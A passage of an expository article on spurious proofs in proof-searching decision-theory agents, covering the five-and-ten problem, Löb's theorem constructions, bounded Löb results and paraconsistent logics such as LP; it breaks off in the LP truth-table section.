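# Spurious proofs in proof-searching agents and how the choice of logic affects them

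## Agents that act on proofs, and the five-and-ten problem

A proof-searching agent is an idealised computer program that chooses an action by looking for mathematical proofs about the results of its possible actions. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, use such programs as models, and nobody runs one for a practical purpose. The models are appealing because they are exact. The agent and its surroundings are both pieces of code, and the agent's reasoning is a list of formulas that anyone can check.

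Under some conditions, an agent that acts on proofs can prove that the better of two actions gives low utility, and so take the worse one. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this a spurious proof: a valid proof of "if I take this action, utility is u" whose conclusion is true only because the agent does not take the action.

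### The design

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev set out the basic design in August 2010, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It has two programs. A() is the agent, and it returns a number that stands for an action. U() is the world. It calls A() and returns the utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's standards. Neither program takes input or uses chance, so each has exactly one possible output. A() has the source code of both programs and is meant to make U() return as high a number as possible. Its programmer must write it without seeing U() in advance.

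The agent A() goes through formal proofs up to some maximum length and keeps every theorem of the form "A() = a → U() = u", meaning "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". When the search ends, it returns the a from the theorem with the largest u.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Let action 1 be taking the second box alone and action 2 taking both:

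```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box1 + box2 if A() = 2, otherwise box2
```

A() appears twice in the code of U(), once for the prediction and once for the choice. Short proofs from that code alone show that A() = 1 → U() = 1000000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1000, without using the inner workings of A(). The agent returns 1 and receives 1000000.

A much cruder method would work for this world. One could replace each call to A() with a constant, run U() once for each constant and keep the best. When a reader pointed this out, Slepnev conceded that his design adds little in such cases. The design is useful when the world contains the agent in a different form. Suppose U() calls a program A2() instead of A(), and A2() is written differently but provably has the same output. Substitution fails because there is no call to A() to replace, whereas a proof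 search can establish that A2() = A() and continue from there.

Researchers wanted such an agent so that it could handle disguised copies of itself. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, including every copy and simulation of that computation. He illustrated the link between copies with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian one shows, though no signal has passed between them. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), on which Slepnev also drew, pursues the same idea. An agent smaller than its surroundings may well share them with a near-duplicate, or with someone who has read its code, and it then needs to work out what follows elsewhere from its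 own choice.

Acting on proofs can work well. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that play a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots that can search through enough proofs always cooperate with each other, although mutual betrayal at first seems equally consistent.

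### Proofs about programs

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a *theory* as a set of sentences that contains all of its own logical consequences. The theories relevant here start from axioms that a computer can recognise. Peano arithmetic, the usual choice, has axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, and the last sentence of a proof is a *theorem*. The most familiar rule is *modus ponens*, which allows B to be inferred from A and "if A then B". A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

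Arithmetic can deal with programs because one can code any text as a number. "This program halts and returns 5" then becomes a statement about numbers, and so does "this sentence has a proof". Logicians write □P for the statement that P is provable in the theory in question. *Löb's theorem and computer programs* describes □P as the claim that a program which checks all possible proofs in turn, looking for one of P, will eventually halt. □P is always about the existence of a certain list of formulas, whatever P itself is about.

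The agent has to look for theorems that mention A(), so its code must contain a description of itself. Pasting in a copy of the code would not work, because the copy would need a copy inside it, without end. Programmers get round this by *quining*, a technique named after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. One part of the program is a template, a text with a gap in it. The other part is an instruction to fill the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. Carrying out the instruction produces the full text of the program, which the program can then use as data. Gödel did the same for sentences. An essay in Inference explains that, for any property arithmetic can express, one can construct a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property.

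In classical logic, "A → B" is the *material conditional*, which means only "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, A → B is true whatever B is, and logicians call it vacuously true. Both "if 7 is even, then 2 + 2 = 5" and "if 7 is even, then 2 + 2 = 4" are true in this sense. The everyday "if" works differently. Someone who drove might say that she would have been late if she had taken the train, but she does not think this is true just because she drove.

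Mathematicians are comfortable with the material conditional because they mostly use it to derive one truth from another. An agent uses it to compare actions, only one of which it will take. A reader of Slepnev's post pointed out the danger in this. Suppose U() returns 1000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and an adviser is nearly certain that A() = 1 → U() = 1 and that A() = 2 → U() = 5. An agent that trusts this adviser takes action 2 and gets 5 instead of 1000. Both claims are then true, the first vacuously because A() is not 1. Slepnev replied that such an adviser could be entirely truthful and still evil, since a true statement isn't necessarily provable. On this view, an agent that requires proof should be safer than one that requires only truth.

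How much safer depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

Suppose P is "2 + 2 = 5". Nearly everyone accepts that Peano arithmetic is sound, so it is true that if it proved 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 would be 5. But if Peano arithmetic proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains that the conditional is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable", because the theory can already refute 2 + 2 = 5. So a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable in it.

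*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refers in its title to a tutorial by Patrick LaVictoire. MIRI's workshops produced some of the work on these agents. The piece gives LaVictoire's view that a theorem about provability should concern anyone who designs agents because it displays the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Proving a sentence usually doesn't change the facts it describes, but proving one about what A() will do can, because A() reads proofs and acts on them.

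### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem gives the agent a very simple choice. It may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it gets.

```
U():
    if A() = 5: return 5
    if A() = 10: return 10
```

*A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) uses this world with different labels for the actions. The theorems A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10 each follow in a few lines from the text of U(), and an agent that compares them takes the $10.

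Suppose, though, that the theory also proves A() = 5. Then a further theorem is only three steps away:

1. A() = 5. (The supposed theorem.)
2. It is not the case that A() = 10. (From 1, since 5 is not 10.)
3. Either it is not the case that A() = 10, or U() = 0. (From 2, by adding an alternative.)
4. A() = 10 → U() = 0. (The same as 3, by the meaning of the arrow.)

The derivation does not use the definition of U(), so it would work equally well with 1 or a million in place of 0. Line 4 is also consistent with the ordinary theorem that A() = 10 → U() = 10, because together they imply that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. But if the agent compares line 4 with A() = 5 → U() = 5, it weighs $0 against $5 and takes the $5.

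Line 4 is true because it is a material conditional with a false "if" part, so a theory can prove it and still be sound. It is wrong only as a guide to choice, where the agent reads it as "if I took the $10, I would get nothing". That reading is false because the world program pays 10 to an agent that returns 10.

A theory can prove A() = 5 while the agent is still deciding, because A() is a deterministic program and a theory like Peano arithmetic can retrace any run that ends. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, concludes that if the agent in fact takes action a, the theory proves that it does, and therefore proves that it takes no other. This holds for sensible agents too. If an agent takes the $10, its theory proves both A() = 5 → U() = 0 and A() = 5 → U() = 1000000. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*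 similarly notes that one of the two conditionals the agent compares must be vacuous. Spurious theorems therefore always exist, and what the agent does depends on which ones its search finds before it acts. A proof that retraces the whole run is too long for the agent to have examined during that run, so the worry is that the search will find a shorter proof of a spurious theorem.

In 2010 Slepnev had a reason to think his agent was immune. If its search found a proof that it will not take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields a million. Since the agent chooses the action with the largest u it has proved, it would then take the $10, and the theory would have proved something false. If the theory is sound, the search therefore never finds such a proof. This argument works for an agent that keeps searching until it finds the proof about the million, but not for one that stops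 early, for example as soon as it has one theorem for each action. Fallenstein treats the design in roughly that form, with one utility proved per action and then a comparison. Slepnev later built an agent that takes the $5 because of a valid proof, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Fallenstein with noticing the problem first.

A vacuously true implication can make an action look better than it is as easily as it can make one look worse. LessWrong's *5-and-10* entry records a version in which the agent reasons that $10 is more than $5, so it will never choose the $5. "I choose the $5" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything, including an enormous payoff, so the agent concludes that it should choose the $5. The entry notes that whether a given program can make this mistake depends on what the program can deduce about itself.

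Fallenstein's note traces the problem more specifically to comparing actions. An agent that only wants to guarantee a fixed result, such as a utility of at least 7, can act as soon as it proves that a particular action achieves it. Because the agent then takes that action, the "if" part of the conditional is true and the conditional is not vacuous. An agent that compares actions can go wrong because it relies on a conditional about an action it will not take. This can happen even if the agent has just one fallback action, which it abandons when it proves that another action is better. If the fallback is taking the $10, a spurious proof that this yields a utility of 1 will make the agent take the $5.

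Replacing proofs with probabilities does not obviously help. The usual way to predict an action's result is to calculate P(B | A), the probability of result B given action A, which is P(B and A) divided by P(A). Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain it will not do A has to divide zero by zero. They also remark that people seem to choose well despite this kind of problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what taking the $5 would mean ("I'd have to be blind!"), but she still takes the $10.

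Slepnev had hoped that results like his would one day let ordinary implication replace a separate theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames spurious proofs on this use of the logical "if" where the agent needs the counterfactual one. Existing theories of counterfactuals offer little help, because most of them deal with situations that are false but possible, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that it is logically impossible for a deterministic program to return anything other than what it does return.

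That leaves the logic itself. The proof used two rules to get from line 2 to line 4. One lets a reasoner add any alternative to a true statement, and the other treats "not A, or B" as "if A then B". Classical logic has both, along with explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Other logics give up one or more of these rules. The questions are which rules the failure depends on, and whether an agent can do without them and still reason well enough to take the $10.

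## How an agent comes to prove that the better action is worse

The agent Slepnev designed in 2010 was safe from spurious proofs because of the way it searched. In March 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev showed that not all agents are safe by constructing an example with two programs. One finds a spurious proof, and the other checks the proof and acts on it.

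### Slepnev's construction

The program that acts is A. It takes a proof P as its input, and Slepnev's first attempt looks like this:

```
U():
    if A(P) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        A(P) = a → U() = u   and   A(P) ≠ a → U() ≤ u:
            return a
    otherwise: choose by some other method
```

Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent A accepts a proof only if it shows that taking action a yields exactly u and that not taking a yields at most u. This looks like a sensible test of whether a is the best action, and it doesn't favour action 1.

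This version cannot work because P would have to contain statements about A(P), and therefore its own full text and more. Slepnev avoids this with a third program, Q, which takes no input and returns a proof. The expression "Q()" is short no matter how long that proof is.

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u   and   A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u:
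            return a
    otherwise: choose by some other method
```

What A does now depends on what Q returns. Slepnev has Q go through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof of one particular statement, X:

X: A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5

X mentions Q, and the code of Q contains X, so the two definitions refer to each other by quining. X amounts to the claim that action 1 is best. Anyone who reads U() would call its second half wrong, since every other action pays 10. Yet X has a proof. To see why, start by supposing that it does and follow the code:

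1. Suppose X has a proof.
2. Q tries every proof in turn, so it reaches a proof of X and returns it.
3. A checks this proof, finds that it is valid and has the right form, with a = 1 and u = 5, and returns 1.
4. U() takes its first branch and returns 5, which makes the first half of X true.
5. The second half of X begins "if A(Q()) ≠ 1". That is now false, so the second half is true as well.
6. Therefore X is true.

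These steps only trace what three programs do, so a theory like Peano arithmetic can carry them out and prove □X → X. In step 1 we only supposed that X has a proof, but by Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □X → X also proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, A returns 1, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Besides the agent's code, this argument relies on two logical principles. The first, used in step 5, is that a conditional is true if its "if" part is false. Without it, the theory could prove that the agent takes action 1 and still have no grounds for any claim about the utility of the other actions. The second is Löb's theorem. Without it, □X → X would still be correct but wouldn't by itself yield X, and Q might search forever. A logic that blocked either principle would stop this derivation.

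Q could not supply a proof that action 1 yields 7, because A would then take action 1 and receive 5, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. The misleading part of X therefore has to concern the action that A does not take.

In the comments on the post, Vladimir Nesov attributed the danger to Q accepting only a spurious proof and A acting on whatever Q returns. An ordinary search would have done well in this world, because the non-spurious proof that action 2 is best takes only a few lines. Slepnev concluded that an agent of this kind can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, since valid proofs can lead it to take arbitrary actions.

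Q is also extremely slow, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev asked whether Q could write the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, which he had tried and failed to do. The commenter gRR suggested joining a proof of "if Q() is a valid proof of X, then X" to a proof of "Q() is a valid proof of X", but nobody in the discussion followed this up.

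### How it can happen by accident

Slepnev built Q to mislead. But a spurious proof may come from the agent itself as well as from an adversary, as Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, points out in a survey of flaws in decision-making that an opponent could exploit. Slepnev found this possibility the more troubling one. His example changes only the better branch of the world:

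```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise:
        carry out a long computation
        return 10
```

A genuine proof that action 2 is best must now show that the long computation ends and that U() then returns 10, which makes the proof much longer unless there is a shortcut. The spurious proof stays about the same length because, once it shows that the agent takes action 1, it doesn't need to cover the other branch.

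Slepnev notes in *A model of UDT without proof limits* that the spurious proof is probably longer than the source code of U(), because a proof has to state what it proves. But a few lines of code can describe a computation that runs for years, so the genuine proof can still be far longer than the spurious one.

Suppose a designer wants to save time and has the search begin with the actions likely to have short proofs. The search starts with action 1 and looks for a proof that it is best, just as Q does, although the designer only wanted it to be efficient.

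Slepnev points out that if the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 really is the better choice, but the agent may still take it because of the spurious proof. A designer who tested the agent in this world would see it choose correctly and miss the fault.

One might hope to use proof length the other way round, as a test of which conditionals to trust. Scott Garrabrant made an informal conjecture along these lines. Roughly, if "A → B" has a short proof and A has no comparably short refutation, then B is what would really have happened if A had been true. The thought is that a spurious proof works by refuting A, so it should be unavailable when A is hard to refute. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world where this fails:

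```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if Peano arithmetic proves A() = 1 → U() = 10: return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would yield 0. Intuitively, the action would yield 10, since Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes. The proof goes as follows. Suppose A() = 1. Then, by the code of A(), the theory proves A() = 1 → U() = 10. It also proves A() = 1, because a proof can follow the run step by step. So it proves U() = 10, and therefore its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so U() returns 0.

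This derivation is short, and Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot refute A() = 1 at all. A refutation would have to prove that some statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic. Because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, Peano arithmetic would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory. The conditional therefore passes Garrabrant's test by a wide margin but is still a bad guide to what action 1 would lead to.

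### Attempts to mislead an unbiased search

A commenter called orthonormal asked whether the trick needs a biased program like Q. Suppose A lists proofs by length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. Could someone write a world in which a spurious proof comes first? Slepnev didn't know. gRR made several attempts, each aimed at getting A to prove the counterpart of X, which the thread calls S:

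S: A() = 1 → U() = 5, and A() ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5

In the first attempt, U() searches for a proof of S up to some very large length. If it finds one and the agent has taken action 1, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem needs □S → S, which the code does not establish. Even if S has a proof, A might first find a proof in favour of another action and stop there.

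gRR then had U() falsify any rival proof. If U() comes across a proof that some other action a is best and yields u, it pays u − 1 to an agent that takes a and u + 1 to one that does not. Either way, what the rival proof established is false. So if the theory is sound, A will never find such a proof.

Slepnev replied that the theory itself has to prove □S → S, and it cannot assume its own soundness, because that would imply its own consistency. gRR tried to cover the inconsistent case separately, arguing that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including □S → S. But this only gives "either □S → S, or □(□S → S)", and Slepnev pointed out that the second alternative does not yield □S → S.

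In a further version, U() finishes searching for S before it searches for any rivals. S is then provable, but gRR noticed that the proof no longer depends on the agent. U() always finds S, so it always returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. Action 1 is therefore the best choice, and the agent has not been misled.

The most elaborate attempt gives U() a stronger theory than A has: Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It derives A() = 1 in eleven steps, ending with Löb's theorem. Slepnev questioned the second step, which assumes that if some u makes "action 1 yields u and anything else yields less" true, then no similar statement in favour of another action can be true.

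But suppose A() returns 2 and U() returns 0. "Action 1 yields 1, and anything else yields less" is true, because the agent did not take action 1 and got 0. "Action 2 yields 0, and anything else yields no more" is also true, because the agent did take action 2. Each statement contains a vacuous conditional. gRR had read them as real comparisons that exclude each other, much as the agent does. Nobody in the discussion answers this, so it leaves orthonormal's question open.

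### Agents that compare and agents that do not

Fallenstein wrote the December 2013 note partly to explain why one kind of agent avoids the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described this agent earlier that year, in a paper about agents that build successors. The agent takes an action a only after proving a → G, where G is the statement that some goal has been achieved, so it never has to prove anything about an action it rejects.

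An agent that seeks only a guaranteed minimum, which Fallenstein calls a *satisficer*, has the same structure. Neither agent can act on a spurious proof, because each takes the action that its proof is about.

A *maximiser*, in contrast, proves a utility for every action and takes the action with the highest. The agent with a single fallback action, which Fallenstein calls a *meliorizer*, has the same problem. It takes the fallback unless it proves, within a time limit, that some other action yields more, and Slepnev's construction carries over to it with little change. The problem therefore matters even if a realistic agent can rarely find the optimal action, let alone prove that it is optimal, which is an objection Fallenstein considers.

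| Agent | What it proves before it acts | Exposed to spurious proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | A utility for every action | Yes |
| Meliorizer | That the chosen action yields more than the fallback | Yes |
| Satisficer | That the chosen action yields at least a fixed amount | No |
| Goal-seeking agent (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff) | That the chosen action achieves the goal | No |

The agents in the last two rows are safe because they don't compare actions, but this has drawbacks. A satisficer with a threshold of $4 may take the $5 after finding a genuine proof that it meets the threshold, and one with a threshold of $11 will never find a proof to act on.

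### Is the agent built to fail?

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent that needs no separate Q. It searches for proofs of statements of the form

A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes P true, half of it vacuously. By Löb's theorem P is provable, so an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5. Letting it think for longer does not correct the error.

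A forum post called *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from "P has a proof" to "the agent takes the $5". Its author reads this step in two ways. On the first reading, the agent stops at the first comparison it proves. It might then prove that the $10 is better before it reaches P, and it cannot rule this out without something like a proof of its own consistency. On the second reading, the agent ignores everything except P. The step is then valid, but someone has hard-coded the agent to look for one arbitrary bad statement, so its failure is unsurprising. The author suspects that the argument conflates "P is provable" with "this search finds P".

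The first half of this objection is right, and Slepnev made the same point against gRR. The second half does not apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. Any proof with x greater than y makes this agent take the $5, so the order in which it finds such proofs doesn't matter. A proof that favours the $10 does not stop the search, because the agent takes the $10 by default. In Fallenstein's terms, it is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback. A programmer could write it in good faith, intending it to keep the $10 unless it finds something better.

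Still, the agent does treat its two actions differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by giving it a default. They also consider an agent that stops at the first proof it finds about what both actions yield, then takes whichever action is better according to that proof. What this agent does depends on the order in which it searches. Starting with short proofs does not make it safe in general, because spurious proofs can be short too. Löb's theorem therefore gives a complete argument only against agents whose search no genuine proof can cut short, which includes agents with a good default.

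One commenter on the post said that the problem is not specific to any one algorithm. The commenter described it as working out how an agent would have to reason to take the $5, and said that finding out usually requires altering the algorithm, which can be instructive even if the change breaks it. The author answered that this was a different topic and that the doubt was about the use of Löb's theorem.

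### Searches of limited length

A second objection to the use of Löb's theorem applies even to agents with a fallback. The mathematician Andrew Critch stated it in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. IndignationBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect"; otherwise it cooperates. It can prove this statement about CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot always cooperates. A proof would make IndignationBot defect, which would make the statement vacuously true. Because this implication is itself provable, the statement is provable by Löb's theorem.

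But no program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. A real program has to stop somewhere, say after checking all proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. Reading its code then shows only that the statement is true *if it has a proof within the limit*. Löb's theorem requires showing that the statement is true if it has a proof of any length, and a proof beyond the limit would not affect what the program does. So spurious proofs might arise only because we imagine agents with infinite resources.

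Critch reported in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that IndignationBot still defects against CooperateBot when its proof search is limited to k symbols, if k is large enough. The proof appeared in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and Critch published a journal version in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

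The method is to treat the limit as a variable. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement about the agent whose limit is k. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state the theorem in roughly this form:

- Suppose that, for some number k₁, the theory proves "for every k greater than k₁, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]".
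- Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k greater than k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

The first line requires only what can be shown from the code, provided that one proof covers all large limits. The second line means that φ[k] has a proof short enough for the agent with limit k to find.

This is possible because a large number can be written with few symbols. For example, 10^100 has only 101 decimal digits. A proof about an agent with that limit has to mention the limit, perhaps many times, but it can still be far shorter than 10^100 symbols. As k grows, the allowed proof length grows much faster than the number of digits needed to write k.

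Critch's theorem places four conditions on the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in a number of symbols proportional to the logarithm of k.
- It allows abbreviations, so that long formulas need not be written out each time.
- It can check its own proofs cheaply. If a statement has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and this second proof has a length at most proportional to ℓ.

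The 2016 paper also allows the agent's limit to be another function of k, as long as it grows fast enough compared with the lengths of the proofs involved.

Duclaux and colleagues removed the need to assume these conditions. They work in a specific extension of Peano arithmetic that writes numbers in binary, which satisfies the first two conditions, and they do not use abbreviations. They prove a weaker version of the last condition, that the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial in ℓ. This is enough because any fixed power of the logarithm of k grows more slowly than k. They also formalised their framework in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

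The bounded theorem also applies to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. Let φ[k] be their statement P for a version of the agent that searches proofs of up to k symbols. If k is large enough for the search to run as described, it follows from the code that if φ[k] has a proof within the limit, then the agent takes the $5 and φ[k] is true. So the agent takes the $5 for every k above some threshold.

No one knows where such thresholds lie. The theorem shows that k₂ exists without giving its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the size of k as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to work out how much searching such arguments need to succeed. As a first step, Levine suggests running the search for two simple agents in a weak system and recording the smallest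 k at which they cooperate.

Until someone has such figures, a designer cannot tell whether a given search is short enough to be safe. Below the threshold, Demski and Garrabrant's agent may find no spurious proof and take the $10 by default, but with more computing power it finds the proof and takes the $5.

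## Where explosion comes from, and the logics that reject it

Soon after Slepnev published his example, Armstrong (2012), in *Paraconsistency and relevance*, suggested that logics without some of the classical rules might solve the problem. Logicians had studied such logics for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to agents. Many wanted to drop explosion, the rule that any statement follows from a contradiction.

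Simple examples can make explosion look silly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats the philosopher Mark Colyvan's mock proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, so the Riemann hypothesis is true. Explosion is also a practical worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes a computer that stores a large amount of information, some of it inconsistent because of data-entry mistakes. If the computer reasons classically from this information, it can derive any answer to any query.

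Yet the argument for explosion takes only five lines, and each of them looks harmless. Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", and let B be any statement at all:

1. A ∧ ¬A. (The contradiction.)
2. A. (From 1, by conjunction elimination: if "A and C" is true, so is each part.)
3. ¬A. (From 1, by the same rule.)
4. A ∨ B. (From 2, by disjunction introduction: if A is true, so is "A or B".)
5. B. (From 3 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism: if "A or B" is true and A is not, then B is.)

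Suppose the shop is both open and not open. Since the shop is open, it is true that the shop is open or the Moon is made of cheese. But the shop is not open, so the Moon must be made of cheese. William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, and logicians now name it after C. I. Lewis, who published it much later in a textbook with C. H. Langford.

### What it would cost to reject each step

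To avoid line 5, a logician has to give up one of the three rules or stop chaining them together. MacFarlane (2016) goes through the options in *Relevance Logic*, a handout for a course at Berkeley.

Conjunction elimination is hard to give up, because a person who accepted "A and C" but not A would hardly be using "and" with its usual meaning.

Some logicians have given up disjunction introduction. In William Parry's system of "analytic implication", a conclusion may not contain any variable that is missing from the premises, so A does not imply A ∨ B. The five-and-ten proof also relied on disjunction introduction, so it would fail in such a system. But giving up the rule has serious drawbacks. MacFarlane asks what could be more relevant to "P or Q" than P. Also, if "spouse" means "husband or wife", then "all husbands are spouses" should be true by definition, but on Parry's account it isn't.

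Timothy Smiley proposed rejecting the chaining of proofs, which means accepting every step above while denying that line 5 follows from line 1. In MacFarlane's version, an argument is valid if it has the same form as some classically valid argument whose premise is not a contradiction and whose conclusion is not a tautology, a statement true by its logical form alone. This keeps nearly all classical reasoning. However, it still allows the inference from "(P ∧ ¬P) ∨ R" to "Q ∨ R", and the natural way to prove that is to take the two alternatives in turn and use explosion on the first. The greater difficulty is that mathematicians constantly prove a result and then build on it, and Armstrong asks what purpose a proof system would serve if they could not.

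That leaves disjunctive syllogism, the rule most of these logics drop. The Cologne School, a group of logicians of the late fifteenth century, already argued against explosion in this way. At first it seems the strangest choice, because people use the rule whenever they rule out suspects in a murder mystery, and MacFarlane concedes that its premises hardly seem irrelevant to its conclusion. But rewriting the premises makes the choice less strange. By the ordinary rules for "and" and "or", (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A is equivalent to

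(A ∧ ¬A) ∨ (B ∧ ¬A)

Disjunctive syllogism infers B from "A or B" and "not A". If B is true, there is nothing to prove. If A is true, it contradicts "not A", and B follows only by explosion. Someone who already rejects explosion therefore has a reason to reject disjunctive syllogism, but this argument won't persuade someone who accepts both.

In 1948, the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski found a different way to avoid explosion when A and ¬A are separate premises. He imagined a discussion in which a statement holds if at least one participant holds it. One person may assert A and another ¬A, but no sensible participant asserts both, so A ∧ ¬A never holds. If it did, everything would still follow from it. *Adjunction*, the rule that joins two accepted statements with "and", therefore fails. Disjunctive syllogism also fails when its two premises come from different people, since nobody then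 believes both.

### Explosion and the vacuous conditional

Armstrong's post originally confused explosion with a different principle of classical logic, that a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The commenter JonathanLivengood pointed out that false beliefs, however many, lead to explosion only if they contain a contradiction. Armstrong agreed that he had been "very sloppy" and corrected the post.

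Write "⊢" between premises and a conclusion that one can derive from them. The two principles are then:

- Explosion: A, ¬A ⊢ B
- The vacuous conditional: ¬A ⊢ A → B

Explosion needs two contradictory premises, so it never applies in a consistent theory. The five-and-ten proof instead uses the vacuous conditional, in a theory that may well be consistent. The vacuous conditional needs only one premise, which may be true.

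Another commenter, endoself, objected that paraconsistent logic is a dead end because a system that believes both A and ¬A has already made a mistake. This is a fair objection to logics designed to limit the damage from bad data, but it does not apply to spurious proofs, which arise without any mistake in the theory. It does suggest, however, that removing explosion alone may be the wrong fix for them.

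The two principles are easy to confuse because in classical logic each one yields the other. The *deduction theorem* says that if B follows from A together with some other premises, then A → B follows from the other premises alone. Applying it to explosion, A, ¬A ⊢ B, gives the vacuous conditional, ¬A ⊢ A → B. Conversely, adding the premise A to the vacuous conditional gives B by modus ponens, which is explosion again. So a logic can have one principle without the other only if the deduction theorem or modus ponens fails for its conditional.

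### The Logic of Paradox

LP, the Logic of Paradox, has the vacuous conditional but not explosion. Florencio Asenjo first proposed building a paraconsistent logic from extra truth values, and Graham Priest published LP in 1979. Its three values are t (true only), f (false only) and b (both true and false). Priest had in mind sentences such as "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. One can also read the values as a record of what somebody has accepted, so that b marks a statement that the person has accepted along with its negation. On that reading, using LP does not require believing that any contradiction is true.

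With the values ordered f < b < t, ∧ takes the lower of two values, ∨ takes the higher, and ¬ swaps t and f but leaves b unchanged. The last column below is the material conditional, "not A, or B", which logicians write as A ⊃ B when they reserve the arrow for another kind of conditional.

| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
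| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion has the value t or b whenever all its premises do. Logicians call these two values *designated*.

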